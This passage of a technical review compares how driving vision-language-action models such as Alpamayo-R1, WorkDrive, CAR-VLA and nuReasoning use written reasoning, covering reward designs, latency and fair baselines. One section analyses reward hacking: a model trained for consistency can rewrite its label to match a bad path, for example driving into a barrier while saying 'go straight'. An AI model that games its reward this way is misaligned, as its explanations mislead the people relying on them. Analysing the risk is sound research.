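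Their training experiment is more informative. They trained separate versions of one fine-tuned model with different rewards, using about 100,000 scenes, mostly or entirely from the United States. They then tested these versions on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran five consistency checks on each output, including whether the description matched the image and whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre.

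| Reward | ADE | Path matches manoeuvre | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | 6.12 m | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Distance from the recorded path | 4.17 m | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Grade from 0 to 5 | 4.28 m | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| Trace makes the model's own path more probable | 5.55 m | 51.6% | 25.0% |
| Path is more probable after its own trace than after traces for other manoeuvres | 4.20 m | 73.4% | 43.9% |
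| Learned critic plus distance | 4.32 m | 82.5% | 61.4% |

Rewarding distance alone made the text and path agree more often, even though nothing rewarded the text. So any reward that improves the path might produce some of the consistency gain that NVIDIA attributes to its special reward.

The 0-to-5 grade improved the path in this experiment, whereas it made the path worse in NVIDIA's. Both experiments used the same rubric, but the judge here also received the planned and recorded waypoints, so a bad path could lower the grade. Anyone reporting a "reasoning reward" should state what the judge receives.

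The learned critic is a small model that estimates the probability that each link holds. The reward adds the logarithms of the five probabilities, so a single low probability sharply reduces the total. Five links at 0.9 give −0.53, but lowering one of them to 0.05 gives −3.42. This reward produced the most consistent outputs, but ADE was 0.15 m higher than when distance alone was rewarded. Part of the gain in consistency may come from how it was measured, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results.

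Rewarding traces that made the model's own path more probable lowered overall consistency from 27.7% to 25.0%. This reward relies on the model's existing associations. If the model tends to plan a faster path after writing "slow down", that trace makes the faster path more probable and is rewarded.

### WorkDrive: consistency as the only reward

Jiang and colleagues removed the judge and the trajectory reward. Their recordings show roadworks, where cones and barriers override the lane markings that driving models usually rely on. General models notice these objects but tend to base their explanations on familiar ones, such as traffic lights. The teacher model's object list is meant to correct this. Separate vision models detect and track the objects and estimate their relative depth. GPT-5.2 scored the finished labels, and only those with at least 8 out of 10 entered the training set.

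The data consists of 801 training clips and 110 validation clips from ROADWork, a public dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model receives three images and the car's five latest positions. It writes an explanation and one of five steering meta-actions, then predicts 15 trajectory points. ROADWork gives positions in image pixels, so the errors are also in pixels. They don't convert simply into metres because a pixel far up the road covers more ground than one near the car.

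To set the reward, a program calculates the average curvature of the planned path and classifies it as straight, steering or sharp steering. The reward is 1 if this class matches the stated meta-action, 0.5 if only the direction matches, and 0 otherwise. An answer with missing or misplaced parts also gets 0. The model produces four outputs per scene, and training doesn't penalize the model for drifting from the fine-tuned version.

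| Training | Average error | Final error | Collisions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 12.10 px | 42.34 px | 14.66% | – |
| Explanations added | 11.87 px | 41.47 px | 12.34% | – |
| Meta-actions added | 11.01 px | 38.35 px | 11.49% | 80.2% |
| GRPO for consistency | 10.68 px | 35.87 px | 7.03% | 100.0% |

The full method reduced average error by 12% compared with the trajectory-only baseline and halved the collision rate. The explanations account for a small part of this improvement, lowering average error by 0.23 pixels, while adding the one-phrase meta-action lowered it by another 0.86. Nobody tested the meta-action without the explanation.

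GRPO reduced the average error by a further 3%, but its larger benefit was fewer collisions. The error reduction came entirely from the last five points, where the mean error fell from about 26.0 to 24.8 pixels. Over the first ten points, the error rose slightly, from 3.52 to 3.64 pixels.

The researchers repeated the experiment with labels from two teacher models, GPT-5.2 and the open Qwen3-VL 32B, each with and without the object list. GRPO lowered the average error, final error and collision rate in all four cases. It also narrowed the gap in average error between the two teachers' labels from 4.9% to 1.2%, so a team that can't afford GPT-5.2 would lose less accuracy by using Qwen3-VL.

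Jiang and colleagues conclude that consistency can replace an explicit trajectory reward, but the model had already learned the recorded trajectories during fine-tuning. The two stages also differ in more than the reward, since fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights and GRPO changed all the weights. A GRPO run with another reward would help show how much of the gain came from consistency.

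### Changing the text instead of the path

A consistency of 100% doesn't show whether the model changed its path or its label. Before GRPO, most mismatches in WorkDrive were straight paths that the model had labelled as steering. The model could fix these by bending the path or by writing "go straight", and both earn a reward of 1. Fixing the label means changing one short phrase instead of a series of coordinates.

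Suppose a barrier blocks the lane and the model produces one left path labelled "steer left", one straight path labelled "steer left", and two straight paths labelled "go straight". The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the advantages are +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 and +0.25. The two straight paths with matching labels each gain as much as the path around the barrier. A model that already favours straight paths could therefore learn to label them correctly while still driving into the barrier.

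WorkDrive's model must have changed its planned paths, because changing the text alone would have left the errors and collisions the same. But we can't tell from its scores how much of the 19.8-point rise in consistency came from new text. A developer can find out by comparing the manoeuvre the model states with the one the recorded driver made, both before and after training. If consistency rises but these manoeuvres match less often, the model is probably changing its text to fit bad paths.

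NVIDIA's reasoning grade discourages this shortcut, because "go straight" loses points when the reference trace is "nudge left". However, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) argues that the consistency reward ties Alpamayo's reasoning to typical motion and probably harms its answers to unusual causal questions.

A model judge can miss other shortcuts. *CLARity* (2025), which studies language models outside driving, warns that a judge may detect contradictions but lack the expertise to tell real reasoning from a plausible shortcut. It first trains the model to discuss each option separately, then rewards consistency, so the judge has specific statements to check. In the barrier example, the model would explain why the car should pass left rather than stop or go straight.

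*FocusDrive* (2026) avoids the relabelling problem by rewarding only the path's PDM score. Changing the text to fit a bad path doesn't increase the reward, but the reward doesn't directly encourage true text either. Training makes any wording that happens to accompany good paths more likely.

NVIDIA has released the training scripts with customisable rewards that it announced in *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), so outside developers can now run some of the missing comparisons. They could train the same model with only a reward for consistency between reasoning and actions, with only a distance reward that scores the path directly, and with both. This would show whether the consistency reward improves driving beyond what the distance reward achieves alone.

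## Reasoning in the moving car: delay, selective use and shorter forms

When a model writes out its reasoning before planning, the trajectory arrives later, and the car keeps moving during the delay. On an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card, *Alpamayo-R1* reports 29 ms from camera images to trajectory without reasoning, and 99 ms with a 40-token trace. In both cases, processing the inputs takes about 20 ms and generating the trajectory takes about 9 ms. Generating the reasoning text takes the other 70 ms, or 1.75 ms per token. Text generation took a similar share of the time, 53 to 70%, in the robot and driving models that Lu, You and colleagues (2026) tested in *TacitVLA*.

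At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1 m in 70 ms. Generating a 400-token trace at the same rate would take 700 ms, during which the car would travel 9.7 m. A controller can keep following the previous trajectory meanwhile, but that trajectory doesn't account for anything that has appeared since it was planned, such as a cyclist emerging from in front of a stopped truck.

*Alpamayo-R1* gives 100 ms as the typical limit for real-time driving. This leaves room for about 40 tokens, the length used in the timing test, but actual traces can be longer. Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a text-reasoning model from the Alpamayo-R1 team on NVIDIA's public driving data. Its traces averaged 72 tokens, and the longest had 252. At 1.75 ms per token, producing the whole plan would take about 155 ms on average and 470 ms in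 the longest case.

### Reasoning in some scenes and not others

AdaThinkDrive, like AutoVLA, chooses between answering directly and reasoning first. Luo and colleagues built it after finding that models that reasoned did worse than models that didn't in the simplest NAVSIM scenes, but better in the others. They call a scene simple if the car isn't close to a road boundary and no object is likely to affect its decision, and challenging otherwise.

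After fine-tuning on paired answers, the model is trained with GRPO, using 12 outputs per scene. Outputs earn rewards for the PDM score, the end point and the format, plus a bonus of 1 for using the right mode, with or without reasoning. In a simple scene, the bonus goes by default to outputs without reasoning. It goes to outputs with reasoning only if they have the higher average PDM score, that average is above 0.9, and they are in the majority. In a challenging scene, the bonus goes by default to outputs with reasoning, and outputs without reasoning must meet the same three conditions to get it.

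Suppose five outputs in a simple scene use reasoning and average 0.95, while the other seven average 0.85. Reasoning improves the path here, but the outputs without it still get the bonus because they are in the majority. The rule therefore rewards reasoning that improves the path only when it also overcomes a hand-made default. Luo and colleagues use these defaults to keep the model from settling on one mode for every scene.

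The table gives PDM scores and the average time per plan. The paper omits the unit of time, but it is presumably seconds.

| Model | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after it | Time after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 83.3 | 88.3 | 0.68 s |
| Always reasons | 86.2 | 88.9 | 0.86 s |
| Chooses | – | 90.3 | 0.74 s |

Letting the model choose whether to reason in each scene takes 14% less time than always reasoning and 9% more than never reasoning. The model reasons in 96% of challenging scenes and skips reasoning in 84% of simple ones.

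The scores are harder to interpret than the times. The model that chooses whether to reason usually didn't do so in simple scenes, yet it scored 90.7 there, compared with 88.5 for the model that never reasons. It reasoned in nearly all of the most challenging scenes, yet it scored 89.8 there, compared with 87.8 for the model that always reasons. Choosing when to reason can therefore hardly explain either gap.

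Pretraining may explain part of the 1.4-point lead over always reasoning. The model that chooses first was pretrained on a large set of questions about driving. The baselines probably lacked this pretraining, because before reinforcement learning the always-reasoning model had exactly the same subscores as a model the paper lists without it. The pretraining added 1.3 points before reinforcement learning, almost as much as the whole lead. A cleaner test removed only the bonus from the reward, which lowered the score from 90.3 to 89.1.

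Selective reasoning reduces the average delay, but the model still takes the full time to reason about challenging scenes, and some of those scenes need the fastest response.

### Separating difficulty from urgency

A junction with confusing lane markings may need careful thought but no quick reaction, whereas a pedestrian stepping onto an empty road calls for speed and little thought. In *CAR-VLA*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) therefore have their 4-billion-parameter model rate complexity and risk separately before it writes anything else, and the two ratings determine the form of the reasoning. The last column gives the distance a car covers at 50 km/h before the plan is ready.

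| Scene | Reasoning | Reasoning tokens | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, low risk | None | 0 | 1.47 s | 20 m |
| High risk, simple or complex | Main hazard, urgency, possible manoeuvres, safety limit, action | 127 | 1.99 s | 28 m |
| Complex, low risk | Detailed analysis | 505 | 3.47 s | 48 m |

The hazard format is 43% faster than the detailed analysis but half a second slower than writing no reasoning, and the model uses it when a collision may be close. Every answer also contains more than 230 other tokens, mainly for the trajectory. In *Alpamayo-R1*, generating the trajectory token by token takes 222 ms, compared with 9 ms using a separate action expert. Adding such an expert to CAR-VLA would probably save more time in urgent scenes than removing the hazard text.

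The ratings also have to be accurate. If the model misses a pedestrian, it may rate the scene as simple and low-risk and then skip the reasoning that might have corrected the mistake.

CAR-VLA scores 91.1 on NAVSIM, but Chen and colleagues didn't train versions that always or never reason, so it's unclear whether the three formats improved the path. SGDrive, in their comparison table, also scores 91.1 without writing any reasoning. In one recorded pedestrian crossing, CAR-VLA's average displacement error was 1.3 m and AutoVLA's was 9.5 m, but this is a single selected case.

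### Two to six tokens instead of a sentence

XPeng's *XCoT-VLA* reasons in every scene, using only two to six tokens. It learns which tokens to choose from a fixed vocabulary with readable names such as "decelerate", "red light hold" and "left overtake". For a right turn with a pedestrian nearby, it might write "right turn prepare", "decelerate" and "hazard yield".

Most of the training data, 3.1 million samples, is general driving with automatic labels. People labelled the complex interactions, and rules were used to label lane changes. Automatic labelling first determines the manoeuvre from the recorded path. Several vision-language models then generate possible reasons for it, and a program selects the reason with the most agreement and converts it and the manoeuvre into tokens in a fixed order. The models are all given the manoeuvre before they generate reasons, so their agreement doesn't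 rule out hindsight.

In the car, the model writes its reasoning tokens and then fills 24 trajectory positions, one for each quarter of a second. These positions can draw on the reasoning tokens and the images through shared attention layers, but are then processed by their own layers, separate from those used for everything else. When the layers were not separated, fine-tuning on the tokens raised the average forward error over the first two seconds from 0.28 to 1.17 m. Separating them kept this error at 0.28 m, although the forward error at six seconds was still slightly higher than without tokens (3.39 m against 3.25 m).

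The main test compares four kinds of output over six seconds. Errors are in metres, separated into sideways and forward distance.

| Before the trajectory | General driving, sideways ADE | General driving, forward ADE | Lane changes, sideways FDE | Lane changes, forward FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 4.84 |
| Ordinary text | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 3.81 |
| Compact tokens without paired reasons and actions | 0.25 | 1.37 | 0.71 | 3.53 |
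| XCoT tokens | 0.22 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 3.23 |

The short form had the lowest error in every column, so shortening the text didn't reduce accuracy here. But in lane changes, ordinary text achieved almost nine-tenths of the sideways improvement. Stating the manoeuvre seems to matter more than stating it briefly, which fits the small differences between formats that Zheng and colleagues found in their larger models.

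The four models share an image backbone and a trajectory decoder, but the tokens may not account for the whole gain. In a second test on lane changes, XPeng added the tokens without the targeted navigation data. The sideways FDE fell from 1.62 to 1.21 m, while the forward FDE stayed at about 4.84 m. Adding the navigation data lowered the sideways FDE to 1.11 m and the forward FDE to 4.72 m. The paper warns against comparing this test with the main one, but the model without reasoning has the same errors in both, to four decimal places. If the scenes are the same, about half of the sideways gain in the table and nearly all of the forward gain came from something other than the tokens.

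XPeng estimates that six reasoning tokens take 39 to 66 ms on an H100 processor, depending on the length of the input. This is within the 83 ms available when a car plans 12 times a second. Eighty tokens of ordinary text would take 279 to 307 ms. These estimates cover only the reasoning step.

### Writing several parts of the text at once

In *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the long text but generate parts of it simultaneously. Their template has separate fields for details such as weather, lanes, traffic lights and up to four critical objects, followed by summaries and the car's expected behaviour. The completed template is usually 300 to 500 tokens long.

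A dependency graph lists which fields must wait for others. For example, the weather and the traffic lights are independent, but the summary of traffic rules depends on the lights and signs. At each step, the model generates one token for every field that is ready. This adds little time per step, because the processor spends most of a normal step moving data from memory and has computing power to spare.

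Suppose a model writes 40 tokens about each of four objects, then a 20-token decision based on all of them. Generating one token at a time takes 180 steps. Writing the four object descriptions in parallel reduces this to 60 steps, 40 for the descriptions and 20 for the decision. The longest chain of dependent fields determines the time, so parallel generation saves the most time on templates with many independent fields.

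The table gives ADE over 6.4 seconds, followed by the total time per plan on an A100 processor.

| Model | No text | One token at a time | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.76 m, 1.7 s | 2.95 m, 11.3 s | 2.91 m, 4.7 s |
| 1.7 billion | 3.47 m, 2.6 s | 2.86 m, 16.0 s | 2.69 m, 8.2 s |
| 3 billion | 1.97 m, 5.1 s | 2.05 m, 18.2 s | 1.91 m, 8.4 s |
| 0.5 billion, trajectory refined from noise | 4.02 m, 0.3 s | 2.23 m, 8.3 s | 2.78 m, 2.7 s |

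The comparison within each row is better controlled than those in the other studies here, because all versions trained on the same 717,344 samples for the same number of steps. Generating the text in parallel made that step 3.1 to 4.1 times faster. It also slightly lowered the error in the first three rows, perhaps because it kept the model closer to the template.

In the last row, which is closest to Alpamayo-R1's design, parallel generation raised the error by 25%, or 56 cm, compared with writing one token at a time. This is a substantial loss, although Gu and colleagues call it a minor degradation, but the result is still much better than with no text.

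All the versions with text take seconds, partly because the code is far slower per token than the code in NVIDIA's timing test. At Alpamayo-R1's rate, the same speed-up would reduce a 400-token trace from 700 ms to between 170 and 230 ms, which is still too long for a 100 ms limit.

### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning replaces text with internal vectors or other codes that need not correspond to words. In Latent-CoT-Drive, by Tan and colleagues, the model tries out two possible paths before it chooses one. For each second of a path, it generates ten tokens for the car's motion, then two vectors that summarise where other road users will be in relation to the car. Each path covers five seconds, so the two take 120 tokens in total. The model then generates its final trajectory with both paths in its context.

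One attempt might wait behind the stopped truck and the other might pass it on the left. During training, each attempt's vectors come from the recorded positions of other road users, shifted to match the car's proposed position. An oncoming driver therefore never brakes in response to the proposed pass, so the model learns little about how others would react.

| Reasoning | ADE | Off the road within 5 s | Collisions within 5 s |
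|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 m | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| Text | 1.65 m | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Latent | 1.67 m | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Latent, with reinforcement learning | 1.63 m | 3.3% | 0.8% |

The first and third rows are the closest to a fair comparison, since both models used the same recordings and neither had reinforcement learning. But the latent model trained for 10,000 more steps and also learned from the positions of other road users. The comparison with text is much less controlled, because the text model had over 100 times as much pretraining data and only the latent model had reinforcement learning, with ADE as the reward.

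Tan and colleagues write that their final model beats text in every type of scene, but their table shows text with the lower ADE in 9 of 15 types. These include vehicles cutting in, where predicting other cars should be especially useful. Text leads there by 1.88 to 2.39 m. The latent model's overall lead depends heavily on general driving, which makes up 30% of the scenes.

Its default reasoning is also longer than the text model's, at 120 tokens compared with an average of 72. Shorter versions, with 24 to 72 tokens, also improved the path, but that test supplied the true positions of other road users. A fixed length does keep the delay from growing unexpectedly in scenes that would otherwise prompt a long explanation.

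*LaST-VLA* (2026) trains the model's hidden states to match features from two other networks, one specialising in geometry and the other in how scenes change. Chen and colleagues report a NAVSIM score of 91.3, which is 0.2 points above CAR-VLA. The two systems differ in much more than the form of their reasoning, so this gap isn't evidence for either form.

### What a person can still read

The published times were measured on different processors and software, so they can't be compared directly. The next table instead applies Alpamayo-R1's 1.75 ms per token to each form. The distances assume a speed of 50 km/h, and the last column describes what a person might learn in the stopped-truck scene.

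| Form | Added delay | Added distance | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCoT, 6 tokens | 11 ms | 0.1 m | The car will overtake on the left |
| Short sentence, 40 tokens | 70 ms | 1.0 m | A truck blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear, so the car will pass |
| Template in parallel, 400 tokens | 170–230 ms | 2.4–3.1 m | The same, with details of the scene |
| Latent-CoT-Drive, 120 tokens | 210 ms | 2.9 m | Two possible paths, if someone plots them |
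| CAR-VLA's detailed analysis, 505 tokens | 884 ms | 12.3 m | A long analysis of the scene |

Among the forms of reasoning that use words, those with shorter delays generally give less information. An engineer who reads the token "hazard yield" can see that the car is giving way, but not to whom. If the model mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, a sentence could reveal the error, but the token would look the same as in a correct decision. Parallel generation partly avoids this trade-off because it shortens the delay without removing text.

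Latent reasoning isn't necessarily faster than reasoning in text. In its default form, Latent-CoT-Drive would take three times as long as generating a 40-token sentence, and would reveal less. An engineer can convert its motion tokens into paths, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no easy way to turn the vectors into something a person can understand. Such reasoning is worth using only if it improves driving, because it offers passengers and investigators very little.

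A model could also send the trajectory to the controller first and write the explanation while the car follows it. Lu and colleagues do this in robot tasks where later steps need a written record. The explanation then adds no delay if it is finished before the next plan is due, but it can't influence the trajectory it explains.

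## Comparisons in which models trained with reasoning plan better

The delay from generating a reasoning trace is worthwhile if the trace improves the planned trajectory, or if someone needs the text itself. Many papers report better trajectories, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Developers who add reasoning to a model usually also give it more training on eventful clips, which can improve planning without any text.

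In a fair test, researchers fine-tune two copies of the same base model on the same scenes and recorded trajectories for the same number of steps, but include reasoning traces in the training data for only one. They then evaluate both on the same test scenes, with the same inputs and the same number of attempts per scene.

The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 4.1% improvement for NVIDIA's smallest model with reasoning over the same model before fine-tuning. The improvement was only 1.6% over a copy fine-tuned on the same clips without any text.

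Comparisons between different systems are even harder to interpret. On the nuReasoning benchmark, Huang and colleagues report that their own model, nuVLA, scored 73.1 out of 100 when trained with every kind of reasoning label they had. DiffusionDrive, a planner without language, scored 57.9. But nuVLA scored 65.0 when trained without any reasoning labels, so almost half of the 15-point gap is not due to those labels.

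Chance also affects these comparisons, because two training runs with the same setup but different random seeds produce slightly different models. A difference of one or two per cent is convincing only if it recurs over several runs, but most teams publish results from a single run because each one is expensive.

### Alpamayo-R1 on recorded scenes

NVIDIA fine-tuned three copies of one base model on its labelled clips. One learned to produce only the trajectory, another to write meta-actions first, and the third to write the full reasoning trace first. The test clips come from areas that the training data doesn't cover. The comparison meets most of the standard, although NVIDIA doesn't say in its description of the experiment whether the three versions trained for the same number of steps.

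The table gives minADE6 over six seconds, in metres. The last column compares full reasoning with trajectories only.

| Model and test scenes | Trajectories only | Meta-actions | Full reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary scenes, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 1.6% |
| 3 billion, ordinary scenes, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 | 7.0% |
| 0.5 billion, ordinary scenes, with route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 4.8% |
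| 0.5 billion, hard scenes, with route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 | 12.7% |

Full reasoning gave the lowest error in every row and helped most in the hard scenes, which are the source of NVIDIA's headline figure of "up to 12%". The 1.6 cm gain in the first row is small and could be due to chance, and NVIDIA gives no results from repeated runs that would help rule this out.

Much of the gain from reasoning comes from meta-actions, which are short category labels. In the hard scenes, meta-actions lowered the error by 6.6 cm, about half of the 12.6 cm reduction from full reasoning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they gave almost three-quarters of the reduction from full reasoning. But in the smallest model without a route, they slightly increased the error. The missing route can't fully explain this increase, because the 3-billion-parameter model also had no route and still benefited.

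In the same scenes, the larger model gained over four times as much from reasoning as the smaller one. This might mean that bigger models use explanations better, but staged reasoning helped the smallest and largest models about equally in the DriveMA experiments.

Most of the benefit appears late in the path. In the hard scenes, reasoning lowered minADE6 over the first three seconds by only 2.5 cm, from 0.315 to 0.290 m. A car's current speed and heading largely determine its motion for the next second or so. A decision such as whether to pass a stopped truck or wait behind it takes longer to affect the car's position, so if reasoning improves decisions, the gain should appear late.

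Reasoning could lower minADE6 without improving the path the car actually drives, because minADE6 scores only the best of six paths. A model that writes six different traces may produce more varied paths. For the stopped truck, it might write "pass" in some attempts and "wait" in others, which makes at least one path more likely to match the recorded driver's choice. NVIDIA's reward experiments scored a single path, but every model in them wrote reasoning, so they can't show whether reasoning improves that path.

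### Alpamayo-R1 in the simulator

Closed-loop driving avoids this problem because the model has to commit to a path. NVIDIA ran the trajectory-only and reasoning versions, both without a route, through 75 twenty-second AlpaSim scenarios with dense traffic. A run ended at the first close encounter with another road user or when the car left the road. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, gives these results:

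| Measure, as labelled in October 2025 | Trajectories only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that leave the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Runs with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Distance driven between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| The same, ignoring encounters from behind | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

The rates of 17% and 11% correspond to about 13 and 8 of the 75 scenarios. If the ± values are standard errors, the gap between these rates is about 1.7 times its standard error, which is encouraging but could be chance. The difference between the 4% and 3% rates is too small to distinguish from chance.

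NVIDIA has also changed which improvements it reports. The October abstract of *Alpamayo-R1* reports 35% fewer off-road runs and 25% fewer close encounters, and these figures still appear on the paper's publication page and on *alpamayo 1 5 10b*, NVIDIA's catalogue page for a successor model. The latest abstract, dated 7 January 2026, instead reports 35% fewer close encounters and gives no off-road figure. DeepLearning.AI's article *Training Cars to Reason* also describes the fall from 17% to 11% as a fall in close encounters.

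The October table suggests that the January wording is right. With trajectories only, 21% of runs ended in an event, and the car drove 0.38 km per event. If only 4% of runs had a close encounter, ignoring all of them would leave 17%, and the distance would rise to about 0.38 × 21/17 = 0.47 km. NVIDIA reports 0.86 km after removing only the encounters from behind. That is possible if the two row labels are swapped, so that 17% of runs had a close encounter and 4% left the road.

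The figure to use is therefore January's 35% drop in close encounters, from 17% to 11% of runs. The difference in off-road runs is too small to interpret.

This correction changes what we can conclude about safety. By the same arithmetic, encounters from behind fell from about 12% to 6% of runs, which explains nearly all of the improvement. The other cars in this simulation can't react, so they may hit a car from behind if it drives more slowly than the recorded driver did. The reasoning model may have hesitated less. When NVIDIA excluded encounters from behind, the two models drove almost the same distance between events, 0.86 and 0.87 km.

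The test also ignores events more than 4 m from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there. It may therefore miss some of the worst mistakes of either model. In NVIDIA's road tests, a car with Alpamayo-R1 drove through city traffic without intervention, but the tests included no trajectory-only car for comparison.

### nuReasoning: labels in training, no text in the car

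Huang and colleagues come closest to the full standard. Their dataset contains 20,000 twenty-second clips from several US cities, all chosen because something unusual made the driver brake, yield, stop or change lanes. The clips carry three kinds of reasoning label:

| Kind of label | Content | For the stopped truck, it might read |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Positions, distances, speeds and possible conflicts of nearby objects | Truck, 18 m ahead, stationary |
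| Decision | The manoeuvre, the objects that forced it and a one-sentence reason | Move left, because a truck blocks the lane |
| Counterfactual | Other manoeuvres, each rated safe, suboptimal or unsafe | Keeping lane and speed: unsafe, would hit the truck |

Their model, nuVLA, has a backbone of 2 billion parameters and a separate action expert. During training, the backbone learns to write the labels while the action expert learns to predict the recorded trajectory. The action expert uses the backbone's internal features for the images and the prompt, but not those for the written answer. The car can therefore plan its path without generating the written answer, and the labels can affect that path only through their effect on the backbone during training.

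All versions used the same clips, starting model, camera inputs and optimiser settings, and differed only in their reasoning labels. The researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds.

The benchmark's planning score resembles the PDM score:

$$\text{NPS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DA}\times(0.3\,\text{EP}+0.2\,\text{Comf}+0.5\,\text{HL})$$

NC, DA, EP and Comf cover collisions, the drivable area, progress and comfort, as in the PDM score. HL (human-likeness) depends only on the distance between the planned and recorded positions after five seconds, with no human judgment involved. A plan gets full marks within 1 m, half marks at 4.5 m and none beyond 8 m. A safe, comfortable plan with full progress that ends 4.5 m from the recorded position therefore scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.75, which the benchmark reports as 75.

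The table gives averages over the three training runs, with the standard deviation for the last two columns.

| Reasoning labels in training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Human-likeness | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 55.1 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 0.3 |
| Spatial | 94.9 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 61.7 ± 0.5 | 70.2 ± 0.2 |
| Decision | 96.5 | 94.7 | 89.9 | 61.5 ± 0.7 | 71.5 ± 0.4 |
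| Spatial and decision | 96.2 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 ± 0.7 | 71.2 ± 0.3 |
| Decision and counterfactual | 96.1 | 95.9 | 90.3 | 61.4 ± 0.2 | 72.3 ± 0.1 |
| All three | 96.3 | 96.1 | 90.6 | 62.0 ± 0.3 | 72.9 ± 0.1 |

Using all three kinds of label together raised the planning score by 8.3 points, far more than the variation between runs. The share of plans that left the drivable area fell from 8.3% to 3.9%. In a single run of each version, the average displacement error (ADE) of the one planned path fell from 1.94 to 1.56 m, so this gain doesn't depend on picking the best of several attempts.

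The result doesn't depend on the weights in the formula either. Huang and colleagues recalculated the score with five sets of weights, and every version with reasoning labels beat the version without them under all five. For example, with human-likeness reduced to a quarter of the weighted sum and comfort raised to half, the score still rose from 74.4 to 81.8.

Either kind of label alone produced most of the 8.3-point gain, with decision labels adding 7.0 points and spatial labels 5.7. A team that can add only one kind should probably start with decision labels, which also did more to prevent collisions and driving off the road, although spatial labels did more for progress.

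Adding decision labels to spatial ones lowered human-likeness from 61.7 to 60.1, still well above the 55.1 of the model without reasoning labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that a decision such as "slow down gently" doesn't specify when the car brakes, how hard, or where in the lane it drives, so learning to name decisions may compete with learning the precise path. They call this explanation plausible but unproven. Each version was run three times, so the drop of 1.6 points might be partly due to chance. Adding counterfactual labels as well brought human-likeness back to 62.0.

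In a separate test, the researchers removed enough roadworks clips to lower their share of the training set from 43% to 20%, which shrank the set by more than a quarter. The full model's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1, a drop about 60% as large as the one from removing all the reasoning labels. The experiment can't separate the effect of fewer clips from that of fewer roadworks, but it suggests that a team should compare the price of labels with the price of more difficult recordings.

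There is little evidence yet on whether the benefit carries over to other data. On NAVSIM, the model trained with all the labels had a PDM score of 72.7, compared with 82.0 for nuVLA trained on NAVSIM itself. Huang and colleagues give no NAVSIM score for the version trained on their clips without reasoning labels, which would be needed to tell whether the labels helped there. The planning test is also open-loop.

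### LaViPlan: gains of two or three per cent

*LaViPlan* (Oh, 2025) makes a similar comparison on a much smaller scale, with 5,430 roadwork images from ROADWork, the dataset that WorkDrive also uses. A model with 2 billion parameters receives one image and writes what is visible, such as tubular markers and a work vehicle on the right side of the road. It then predicts 20 path points in the image. The text does not name a manoeuvre or give a reason for one.

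Oh first fine-tuned the model on 4,344 images, then trained it with GRPO on the other 1,086, rewarding accurate paths and correctly formatted answers. Errors in the table are percentages of the image size.

| Training | Path | ADE without text | ADE with text | FDE without text | FDE with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Mostly straight | 4.14 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 4.44 |
| Fine-tuning | Curved | 5.46 | 5.31 | 6.65 | 6.51 |
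| Fine-tuning and GRPO | Mostly straight | 3.71 | 3.62 | 3.96 | 3.85 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO | Curved | 4.95 | 4.83 | 6.26 | 6.09 |

The text lowered the error in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 2 or 3%. The explanations in WorkDrive had an effect of about the same size. After fine-tuning, the text helped more on curved paths than on straight ones, but after GRPO the relative reduction in ADE was 2.4% for both, so these results are only weak evidence that text helps more in difficult scenes.

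Other results in the same paper suggest that such small differences could easily arise by chance. The model fine-tuned on 4,344 images had an ADE of 4.12% on the straighter paths, but the one fine-tuned on all 5,430 had a worse ADE of 4.52%. When Oh increased the share of curved paths in the GRPO data from 10% to 30% to 40%, the ADE on straighter paths rose from 3.84% to 5.55%, then fell to 3.62%. Because the results vary this much, a difference of 0.09 points can't be attributed to the text without repeated runs.

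The model's descriptions also became less accurate, even though the paths improved. After GRPO, 33.1% of them contradicted the human-written ones, up from 29.9%. Oh interprets the change in style as a shift towards shorter text about the hazards that matter for planning, and the published examples fit that interpretation. But leaving out details such as a pavement doesn't explain a rise in contradictions.

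### Features, computation or information

Even a fair comparison does not show why the model improved. Learning to write traces may have given the backbone better internal features, so that it represents a blocked lane more clearly whether or not the model writes a trace. Writing a trace may also help while driving, because each token gives the network another round of computation before it outputs a trajectory. Or the labels may contain facts that the trajectory-only model never received.

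These possible causes of the gain lead to different engineering decisions. If the gain comes from better features, the car can avoid the delay of generating text. If it comes from computation, the car needs the extra steps, but they don't necessarily have to be readable words. If it comes from information in the labels, a developer might supply the same facts more cheaply, for instance by training the model to detect objects.

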